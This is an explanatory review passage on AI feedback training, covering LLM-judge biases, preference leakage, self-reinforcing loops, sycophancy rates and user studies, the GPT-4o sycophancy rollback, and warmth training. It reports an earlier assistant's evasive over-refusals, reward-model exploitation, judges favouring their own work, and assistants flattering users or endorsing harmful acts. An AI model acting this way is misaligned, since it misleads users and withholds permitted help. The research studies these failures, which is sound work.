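An earlier Anthropic assistant, trained on human judgements of harm, often gave stock replies like "I can't answer that" on sensitive subjects. Bai and colleagues traced this to crowd-workers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. The assistant trained with AI feedback was almost never evasive, and crowd-workers judged it less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

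The comparison was not quite fair to the human raters. Their instructions told them to choose the more harmless response, and an evasive response is harmless. For the new evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowd-workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The crowd-workers therefore judged the older assistant by a standard that its own raters had never received. Human raters given the new instructions might also have produced better training data. The experiment is good evidence that a model can apply a written standard, but weaker evidence that it does so with less bias than people would.

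The principles also had side effects. With too much training, the assistant became harsh towards users, or added the same reassurance to most of its answers to harmful prompts. When asked whether white people are superior, for example, it rejected the idea and then told the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. None of the principles required this reassurance, but the reward model had evidently learned to score it highly. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

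An AI rater also has preferences that differ from people's. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more flattering version of a response far more often than people did. Lee and colleagues' finding of similar overall performance doesn't rule out such differences, because raters that make different mistakes can still produce equally good assistants on average.

### When a rubric for kindness rewards agreement

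A rubric can introduce an unintended bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this in October 2026, in the same paper as their analysis of human preference data. They searched 3,602 values from a catalogue based on real conversations with an AI assistant for ones that would make an LLM judge favour sycophantic responses. They selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy, user-centricity and social harmony.

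Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics openly rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric penalised responses that challenged the user's position, and the social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric, which prioritised the opposite of that value.

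The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps. They used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and the judge scores them all. Each response's score then becomes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. Dividing by the standard deviation can give a small preference a large effect if little else separates the responses. Suppose two responses agree with the user and score 7.2, and two correct the user and score 7.0. The average is 7.1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the agreeing responses have an advantage of +1 and the corrections have an advantage of −1. Scores of 10 and 2 would give the same advantages.

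Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave each trained model about 3,300 messages containing claims by a user. A separate grader, which was told whether each claim was valid, counted how often the model wrongly agreed. The rate averaged 39.88% after training on the rubrics that emphasised the values and 36.93% after training on the suppressed rubrics, a gap of 2.95 percentage points. The rate was higher with the emphasised rubric in all 20 pairs, and supportiveness had the largest gap, at 5.98 points. The average gap grew from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, so it had not levelled off when training ended.

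Adding such a value to an ordinary rubric would have an effect of less than 2.95 points, because that number is the difference between two opposites. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.89% of the time, about 2 points less than with the emphasised rubrics.

The choice of values matters even more for interpreting the result, because the researchers had deliberately looked for those most likely to cause trouble. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values picked at random, emphasising some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasising others reduced it. So, at least in this one small model, AI feedback can increase agreement when a rubric's wording treats agreement as part of being kind, but it doesn't do so in general.

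This result supports the case for written standards in one respect. Anyone who reads the social harmony rubric can see its fault, whereas finding a similar fault in human preference data would take a statistical analysis. But this only helps if someone reads the rubrics, which is less likely when a model writes thousands of them.

### Does a judge favour its own writing?

LLM judges often choose their own responses over those of other models. A strong model's response may be better, so these choices are evidence of self-preference bias only when they are undeserved.

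Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start by separating the two cases. Where an independent check shows which response is better, the judge's overall bias towards itself is

bias = (share of cases where its own response is worse × average vote for itself in those cases) − (share where its own is better × average vote against itself in those cases)

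A "vote" here is the probability that the judge gives to an option. Suppose a judge's response is better in 60% of cases, and its vote for its own response is 90% in those cases and 45% in the others. Its bias is 0.40 × 0.45 − 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.12, so it overrates its own responses by 12 percentage points, even though it gives the other response the higher probability when that response is better.

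Many earlier studies treated the 45% as undeserved self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues argue that this still confuses bias with difficulty. A model that answered a question wrongly probably finds that question hard, so it may also struggle to judge other answers to it. If it guesses, it will vote for its own wrong answer half the time even with no bias towards it.

Their January 2026 sanity check adds the missing control. They take a question the judge got wrong, replace its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and ask the judge to compare that with the same rival response as before. Then

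excess self-preference = vote for its own wrong answer − vote for the other model's wrong answer

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 evaluation pairs in total. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original method had measured. In 44% of the experiments, the self-preference that remained after the control was zero or negative.

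Judges varied widely around the average. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, but the excess was only 0.3 points. For Qwen2.5 72B, the probability was 62.0% and the excess 19.3 points. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the excess on this test grew steadily with model size, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite tendency when judging news summaries, giving their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior ones.

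These judges are older, and the control is imperfect because two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees, particularly on open-ended tasks where other language models decided which response was better. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they used only answers with the same mistake, or only models of similar ability, so this problem is less serious.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing responses of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses from 20 other models to 100 prompts, and two responses counted as equal if their scores were within 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own response and an equal one, once in each order, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured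 how often the model consistently chose an arbitrarily designated response when neither response was its own.

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three were close to neutral. In pairs that GPT-5 and Gemini judged equal, LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Some of these choices may reflect reasonable disagreement with GPT-5 and Gemini about quality. Even so, self-preference can't be an automatic result of having a model judge its own work, because nearly half of the models favoured others' responses.

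### Do rubrics or hidden names solve the problem?

A rubric with objective criteria should leave a judge less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a program can check, so that the right verdict was known. They looked at criteria that a response had failed and computed

self-preference ratio = rate at which the judge wrongly passes its own responses / rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models

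A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the exact instructions of IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two differed from 1 by more than chance could explain. On programming problems, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass each test, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 was a very accurate judge of code overall, at 97%, so the ratio of 20 compares two rates of error that were mostly small. Its own failures might also be unusually hard to spot, since a strong programmer makes subtle mistakes. Pombal and colleagues checked this by grouping the programs according to how often all 12 judges misjudged them. The ratio for GPT-5 fell to between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups, so difficulty explains part of the effect but not all of it. (In the easiest group, GPT-5 didn't wrongly pass any of its own code.)

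Another explanation is that a model that writes faulty code because it misread the problem may misread it again when judging the code. This would produce a high ratio even if the model had no preference for its own style. It may be just as harmful for training, because the judge would reward the mistakes that the model most needs to unlearn.

In the same study, self-preference was much stronger in pairwise comparisons than with rubrics. Scoring each response on its own gave results similar to rubrics. Rubrics with subjective criteria were still vulnerable to self-preference. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of more than 4 points out of 100 relative to a panel of judges, after allowing for how generous it was in general. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication than on those about accuracy. Some judges, including both Llama models, showed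 no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured its own code, but it was roughly neutral on HealthBench and tended to prefer other models' responses in the equal-quality comparisons. Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model.

Telling an LLM judge who wrote a response can create a bias where none existed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a factor. Ten models each picked 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and the same ten models rated the selections on a 7-point scale. Every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so no judge could recognise its own phrasing.

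At first, seven of the ten judges appeared to favour their own selections. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an average score of 4.88 and those of other models 3.79. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. The average self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

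The judges were then told, sometimes falsely, whether each selection was their own or another model's. Selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had made them. The label accounted for a difference of 0.43 points. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a second test with research proposals, the label "your own" raised ratings of novelty and excitement but lowered ratings of feasibility, so it did not make the judges more generous on every measure.

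Hiding the author's name is therefore a sensible precaution, but some training methods make it difficult. In the first stage of constitutional AI, for example, the model criticises an answer that the conversation presents as its own. This might make the criticism too lenient, although nobody has measured that effect in constitutional AI.

### When does self-preference affect training?

Self-preference can distort a leaderboard without distorting training. In the second stage of constitutional AI, the model being trained writes both responses, and in GRPO it writes every response in the group. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to this model's text, every response gets the same bonus. The bonus then cancels out, because both methods use only the differences between scores.

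Self-preference still matters in two cases. If a preference dataset includes responses from several models, a judge that favours one of them will teach the reward model to favour that model's habits. And if the judge favours particular features of its own writing, such as a certain tone or layout, it can prefer responses with more of those features, even when the same model wrote them all. Published measurements of self-preference mostly compare responses from different models, so they don't show how strong this second effect is. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make models learn faster to exploit the judge's weaknesses, but they did not train any models to test this.

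### Position and earlier scores

AI judges can also show position bias, a tendency to choose the response in a particular place, such as the first, regardless of who wrote it. The baseline comparisons by Yang and colleagues give an idea of how strong this bias is when two responses are equally good. A judge that ignored the order would choose the designated response in both orders for about half of the pairs. DeepSeek R1 did so for 10.5% of pairs and Llama 3.2 3B for 0.7%, which suggests that order determined most of R1's choices and nearly all of Llama's. Asking for a verdict in both orders exposes the bias but takes twice as many judgements. Scoring each response separately avoids the bias.

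Anchoring is the tendency of a judge's score to move toward a number it has already seen. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight judges to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4. This lowered the average score for seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and the share of texts that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 and 14 percentage points. The prompt also mentioned the number of attempts, which may have caused part of the drop. A training pipeline would have the same problem if the judge could see the old scores when re-scoring revised answers.

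### Preference leakage

A model can be a biased judge even when it isn't judging its own output. Developers often use one strong model to write a student model's training data, then use the same model or a related one to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses its title as the term for the inflated scores that result. The judge scores the student higher because the student has picked up habits that the judge favours.

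In the main experiment on preference leakage, three "teacher" models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Each "student" was a base model fine-tuned on one teacher's answers. All three teachers then judged contests between the students. The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the one it gets from its opponent's teacher. The score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the average of the two. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o judges, but only 40% when Gemini judges, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

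With students built on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar for students built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Leakage is common but not universal. One possible reason for the exception is that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had similar preferences, which would lead each to rate the other's student about as highly as its own.

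Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Relation between judge and data-writing model | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer trained on the judge's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
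| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying. A judge's habits passed to one model and then to another with little loss, and a developer who knew only the immediate source of the data might not suspect any connection to the judge.

The training method also mattered. By this measure, an AI model influences another much more by writing its training examples than by rating responses. The 23.6% came from instruction tuning on a teacher's answers. When the students instead learned from human-written answers and then had DPO on the teacher's comparisons, the score was 5.2%. This makes sense because demonstrations show the student how the teacher writes, while a comparison shows only which of two existing responses the teacher prefers.

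The judges did not seem to recognise their students' responses. They did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them, although a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their characteristic style reduced the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The leakage seems to come largely from style and formatting, but about half of it remained after each change.

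Preference leakage can also hide the other biases. A developer who uses the same model to train and evaluate an assistant may conclude from a rising score that the assistant has improved, when the score has risen partly because the assistant has become more like the judge.

### Can a model entrench its own bias?

If a model repeatedly judges its own responses and learns from those judgements, its preferences could strengthen with each round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version of this loop, in which the reward for a response is the log-probability that the current model gives it, so the responses the model was already more likely to write receive higher rewards.

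Suppose a model has only two answers to a question and gives the first 55% of the time. With this reward, the exact solution for RLHF makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability raised to the power 1 + β. At β = 0.5, each round raises the odds of the first answer to the power 1.5. The table compares this with a version in which a frozen copy of the original model judges every round.

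| Rounds of training | Model judges itself | Original model remains the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 61% | 60% |
| 4 | 73% | 65% |
| 6 | 91% | 69% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% |

(Probability of the first answer, with each round starting from the model that the previous round produced.)

The two versions barely differ at first. Later, the self-judging model changes faster, because every shift in its answers also shifts its standard. Whether this is good depends on which answer the model favoured at the start. If that answer is correct, the loop turns a weak tendency to be right into a reliable one. If it is a false claim that pleases the user, the loop makes sycophancy reliable in the same way, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes the two cases. Real judges don't simply reward their most probable answer, and outside evidence such as a unit test or a human comparison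 can stop the process.

Experiments have found parts of this loop but have not established that the whole loop entrenches a judgement bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw inappropriate agreement grow over 1,000 steps, but the judge's rubric stayed the same. Li and colleagues showed that a judge's tendencies can persist when passed through an intermediate model. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wenda Xu and others in which self-preference grew as models repeatedly revised their own answers, but the models were not trained between revisions. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which retrained the reward model on fresh AI-labelled comparisons in each round, a bias grew quickly at first but much more slowly by the fifth round, though this slowdown came with a somewhat smaller improvement in quality.

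## How much do trained assistants agree with their users, and what does that do to people's judgement?

On personal matters, assistants side with users considerably more often than other people do, although the rate varies greatly between models. The effect on users' judgement is less clear, and the results of two large experiments from 2026 seem opposite at first.

### How often assistants take the user's side

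Requests for personal advice rarely have a correct answer, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared models' verdicts with people's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They were studying "social sycophancy", meaning excessive approval of the user's actions, views or self-image. An assistant can show it even while contradicting the user, for example by replying "You did what's right for you" to someone who wrote "I think I did something wrong".

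The researchers gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and members of the Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 families, three kinds of prompt:

- 3,027 general requests for advice
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask who was in the wrong (in all of these, readers had decided against the poster)
- 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

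An LLM judge marked whether each response explicitly approved of the user's action. From these labels the researchers computed

endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving responses + responses that explicitly did not approve)

The models reportedly approved 49% more often than people did. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, averaged over the three sets, because Reddit readers approved of none of the posters and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. On the advice requests, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit disputes and approved of 47% of the harmful acts.

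The endorsement rate leaves out responses that don't clearly take a side. For the median model, only 885 of the advice requests and 1,432 of the harmful statements got a response that did. A model that approves of 47% of 1,432 statements has explicitly approved of about a tenth of all 6,560 harmful statements. Still, a preprint of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the findings held when implicit approval was also counted.

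The Reddit result has a different weakness. Readers had judged every poster to be wrong, so any disagreement with the readers counts as excessive agreement with the user, and a model that answered at random would score about 50%. The 51% shows that the models often failed to tell people they were at fault. A test would need a control, such as the same dispute told by the other person, to show that they failed because the user was the one asking.

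More recent models differ from one another far more than these averages suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 assistants, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, each on 3,298 messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a doubtful claim. Their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Averaged over the models, the rate was 34.2% when the user signalled that they didn't want to hear disagreement and 14.0% when they seemed open to it.

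Developers now track the problem themselves. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026), a report on the model's tests, describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but qualifies this with a point about "wet blanket" responses. The qualification matters because a model can also agree less by discouraging users who are right. The result can't be compared with the rates above, because it comes from Anthropic's own tests and is only relative to one earlier model.

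### What a user profile adds

Many assistants keep notes about their users and add them to the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether this increases agreement. They wrote each message for a particular synthetic person, and directly before it they put either a one-paragraph profile of that person, a profile of somebody else, or a long conversation. Every model received the same text and wrote only the final response.

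| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same person | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| Somebody else's profile | little change |

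(Percentage points relative to the message alone, averaged over 14 models. The long conversations had 32,000 tokens, and the technical ones covered mathematics, science and programming.)

The matching profile increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. The results in the last two rows rule out the profile's format and the prompt's length as explanations. A long personal conversation raised agreement even when it came from a different person, so social context seems to have an effect of its own.

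The model's weights were the same in every condition, so the profile could only bring out a tendency the model already had, perhaps by showing it what this user would like to hear. The size of the effect in real products is uncertain because the people were synthetic, the messages were meant to provoke agreement, and the profile was always accurate and complete, whereas a real assistant's memory may be incomplete or out of date.

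### Advice about a quarrel

Agreement does more harm if it changes what people think or do. Cheng and colleagues studied this in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from Reddit. Readers had judged the person in each dispute to be wrong, but GPT-4o had taken that person's side. Participants, who didn't know the readers' verdict, read a reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or agreed with the readers, then wrote a message to the other party. They also rated how far they were in the right and how willing they would be to repair the relationship by apologising, taking the initiative to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat, with a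 model that the researchers had modified to approve or disapprove of users' actions. The approving version endorsed those actions about as often as leading commercial assistants do.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to an AI or a person | +1.53 | −1.03 |
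| Participant's own conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

(Average rating after approval minus average rating after disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.)

The effects were smaller but still clear for real conflicts, where people knew the whole story and had already formed a view. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50% after approval. One reason may be that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or discuss their point of view.

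Neither the tone of the reply nor its stated source changed how much it influenced participants' judgement, although they trusted it less when they thought an AI had written it. Labelling advice as AI-generated is therefore unlikely to protect people from its influence. The reply had more influence on participants who thought its author was objective, and some participants described the approving model as "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

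These experiments compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition or a group that received no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. But without either comparison, we can't tell which kind of reply changed people's judgements. Suppose participants in the live chat would have rated their rightness at 5 without advice. If approval left their rating at 5 and disapproval lowered it to 4, the difference would be 1 point, about what the experiment found, even though approval had changed nothing.

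It's also unclear who was in the wrong in the conflicts that participants discussed in the live chat. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately prompted people to recall ones that were ambiguous and fairly minor. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, and for them the disapproving model would have been the misleading one.

### Advice about a decision

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), reports an experiment whose main strength is that it includes a group that receives no advice. The 1,510 American participants each faced ten decisions drawn from a set of 30, most of them with money at stake. The set included dividing $3 with a stranger, splitting an investment between savings and shares, working out a tax bill and deciding how much boring work to take on.

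Each decision went as follows:

1. The participant read the task and said which way they were leaning, for example towards giving the stranger little or a lot.
2. The researchers assigned them at random to no chat, an ordinary chatbot or a more sycophantic one.
3. Participants with a chatbot talked to it for up to four minutes. The suggested opening message told it which way they were leaning.
4. The participant made a final choice.

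The ordinary chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, and 62% of its arguments did. By this measure of sycophancy, it was slightly more sycophantic than most of 54 other models that the researchers tested with the same opening messages. But giving more arguments for the user's side is a looser standard than agreeing with a false claim, and on a question of taste it may be good advice.

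To measure the effect, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people with opposite leanings:

polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

A chat with the ordinary chatbot reduced polarisation, which should have risen if chatbots push people further in the direction they already lean. Without a chat, the gap between people leaning towards higher choices and those leaning towards lower ones was 1.03 standard deviations. After a chat, the first group chose 0.11 standard deviations lower and the second 0.10 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only marginally significant increase in the gap was in the task about what people would pay for two bags of coffee.

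Few researchers expected this result. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that chatting with a sycophantic model would increase polarisation.

Part of the reduction comes from three tasks with only two options each. Someone who already favours one option can't choose it any more strongly, so any change has to go the other way. When the researchers used participants' certainty about their choices in those tasks instead of the choices themselves, the overall reduction shrank to 0.13 standard deviations but was still distinguishable from zero.

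The second chatbot had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Its arguments were 77% supportive, and it reduced polarisation by only 0.03 standard deviations. The added sycophancy therefore removed almost all of the moderating effect of advice but did not make people more polarised.

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot made people more moderate because more than a third of its arguments still went against the side they leaned towards. People tend to overlook those arguments, so one new argument can outweigh several they had already thought of. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations, which suggests that participants learned something. Extra time to think doesn't seem to explain the result, since the content of the conversation mattered and the effect was no larger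 in tasks where people deliberated for longer.

Both chatbots made people more certain that they had chosen well. The more sycophantic one raised certainty more but reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always statistically significant. A measure of polarisation would not detect this kind of harm, in which people make much the same choice but trust it more than they should.

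### Do the two experiments conflict?

The experiments differ in what people were deciding, what the researchers compared and what they measured.

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user's own behaviour in a quarrel | Mostly economic choices |
| Comparison | An approving reply or a disapproving one | A sycophantic chatbot or no chat, and two levels of sycophancy |
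| Outcome | Belief in being right and willingness to repair | Final choice, compared with the initial leaning |

In both experiments, the more sycophantic model left people closer to where they had started than the less sycophantic one did. The difference in the economists' experiment was 0.18 standard deviations of polarisation. Their surprising result comes from a different comparison, between an ordinary chatbot and no chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues did not make.

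The two papers conflict in some of their broader claims. Cheng and colleagues warn that uncritical approval may leave people worse off than having no advice, but their experiments can't test this. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Their evidence supports this for decisions like the ones they studied, and they accept that topics closer to a person's identity may be different. Their moral tasks showed the same moderating effect as their other tasks, but deciding how much to give a stranger doesn't require anyone to admit having behaved badly.

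Whether an assistant does harm in a quarrel probably depends on how much it says about the other person's side. An assistant that approves of the user's behaviour and also explains why the other person is upset may have the same effect as the ordinary chatbot in the economists' experiment. If it leaves the other person out, nothing offsets the approval. Adding a group with no chat and a group with an unmodified assistant to the live-chat experiment would help settle this.

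### Do people prefer an assistant that agrees?

Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the approving model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. They conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

In the economists' experiment, participants liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less than the ordinary one. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and they were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task. These differences are tiny, but none suggests that people want more agreement than the ordinary chatbot gave.

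These results are compatible if people prefer approval to criticism but don't want endless approval. They also fit the trend among the 54 models, which all gave more supporting than opposing arguments, though the imbalance has not clearly increased since 2024. Developers may already have reached the level of agreement that users like best, but that level could still be too high for users' own good.

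Both experiments measured reactions to short conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI or used no AI. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group showed a smaller gap between how inclined they were to ask an AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The difference was 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, a small effect that appeared early and lasted. It seemed to come more from feeling understood than from feeling certain, which fits the worry about dependence better than the one about polarisation.

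### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, mentioned earlier as a possible case of users rewarding agreement with their own prompts, shows how users' preferences can mislead a developer. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, when some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

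OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later said that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, fresher data, and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

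An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.5 higher than an agreeable falsehood, while the thumbs data score the falsehood 1 point higher. If the thumbs data have a weight of 20%, the correction still scores higher overall, by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. At a weight of 40%, the falsehood scores 0.1 higher, and optimisation can then widen the gap as described earlier.

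User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. Its other tests looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overrode them because of the positive results from users. The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether people liked a response when they read it.

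OpenAI presented this explanation as an early assessment. It did not report, in either account, a training run that removed only the thumbs data, so how much that data contributed to the problem is unknown. OpenAI also says in the first account that the update adjusted the model's default personality to make it feel more intuitive, and such a change can increase agreement by itself.

### Training for warmth alone

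Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, showed this with ordinary supervised training, without raters comparing responses or a reward model. They rewrote language models' responses from real conversations with people to sound warmer, adding empathy, informal language and validation while aiming to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five existing assistants on the rewritten conversations: two Llama models, a Mistral, a Qwen and GPT-4o.

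Warmth training raised error rates on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. In an example from the project's online summary, most models answer that coughing does not prevent a heart attack, whereas a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

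When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. It was already about 7 points higher without a stated belief, so only about 4 of the 11 points come from the user's belief. The gap also grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, without necessarily stating a belief.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. The warm models' shorter responses explained little of the difference in errors. Instructing the original models to be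 warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone had no effect on people's judgement when the verdict stayed the same. But training a model to sound warmer may also change its verdicts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate warmth with accommodation from human writing, because people who want to sound kind often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone.

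The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) concludes that training a persona can worsen accuracy "even without explicit feedback or preference optimization". The experiment supports this for the errors and agreement that warmth training added, but all five models were already finished assistants when that training began. Earlier preference training could have created or strengthened a link between kindness and agreement, which warmth training then brought out. Giving a base model the same warm and cold training would help show whether the link existed before preference training.

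## Does preference training make models overconfident?

Preference training tends to make a model state more confidence in its answers. The effect on calibration is less clear, because the same training can also make more of the answers correct. If a model always states 98% confidence and its accuracy rises from 55% to 74%, its calibration improves, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

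### Two kinds of confidence

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read this from the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. It can also mean the confidence the model states, such as "I'm 90% sure", which it generates like any other text. A model might give option B a probability of 0.6 but then write that it is 95% sure. Users normally see only the stated confidence.

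A calibration plot groups answers by confidence and shows how often the answers in each group are correct. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) includes one for practice questions from the US medical licensing exam. In the group of answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. At a similar probability, only 55% of GPT-3.5's answers were correct.

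The usual summary of such a plot is

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|)

Suppose a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. The calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

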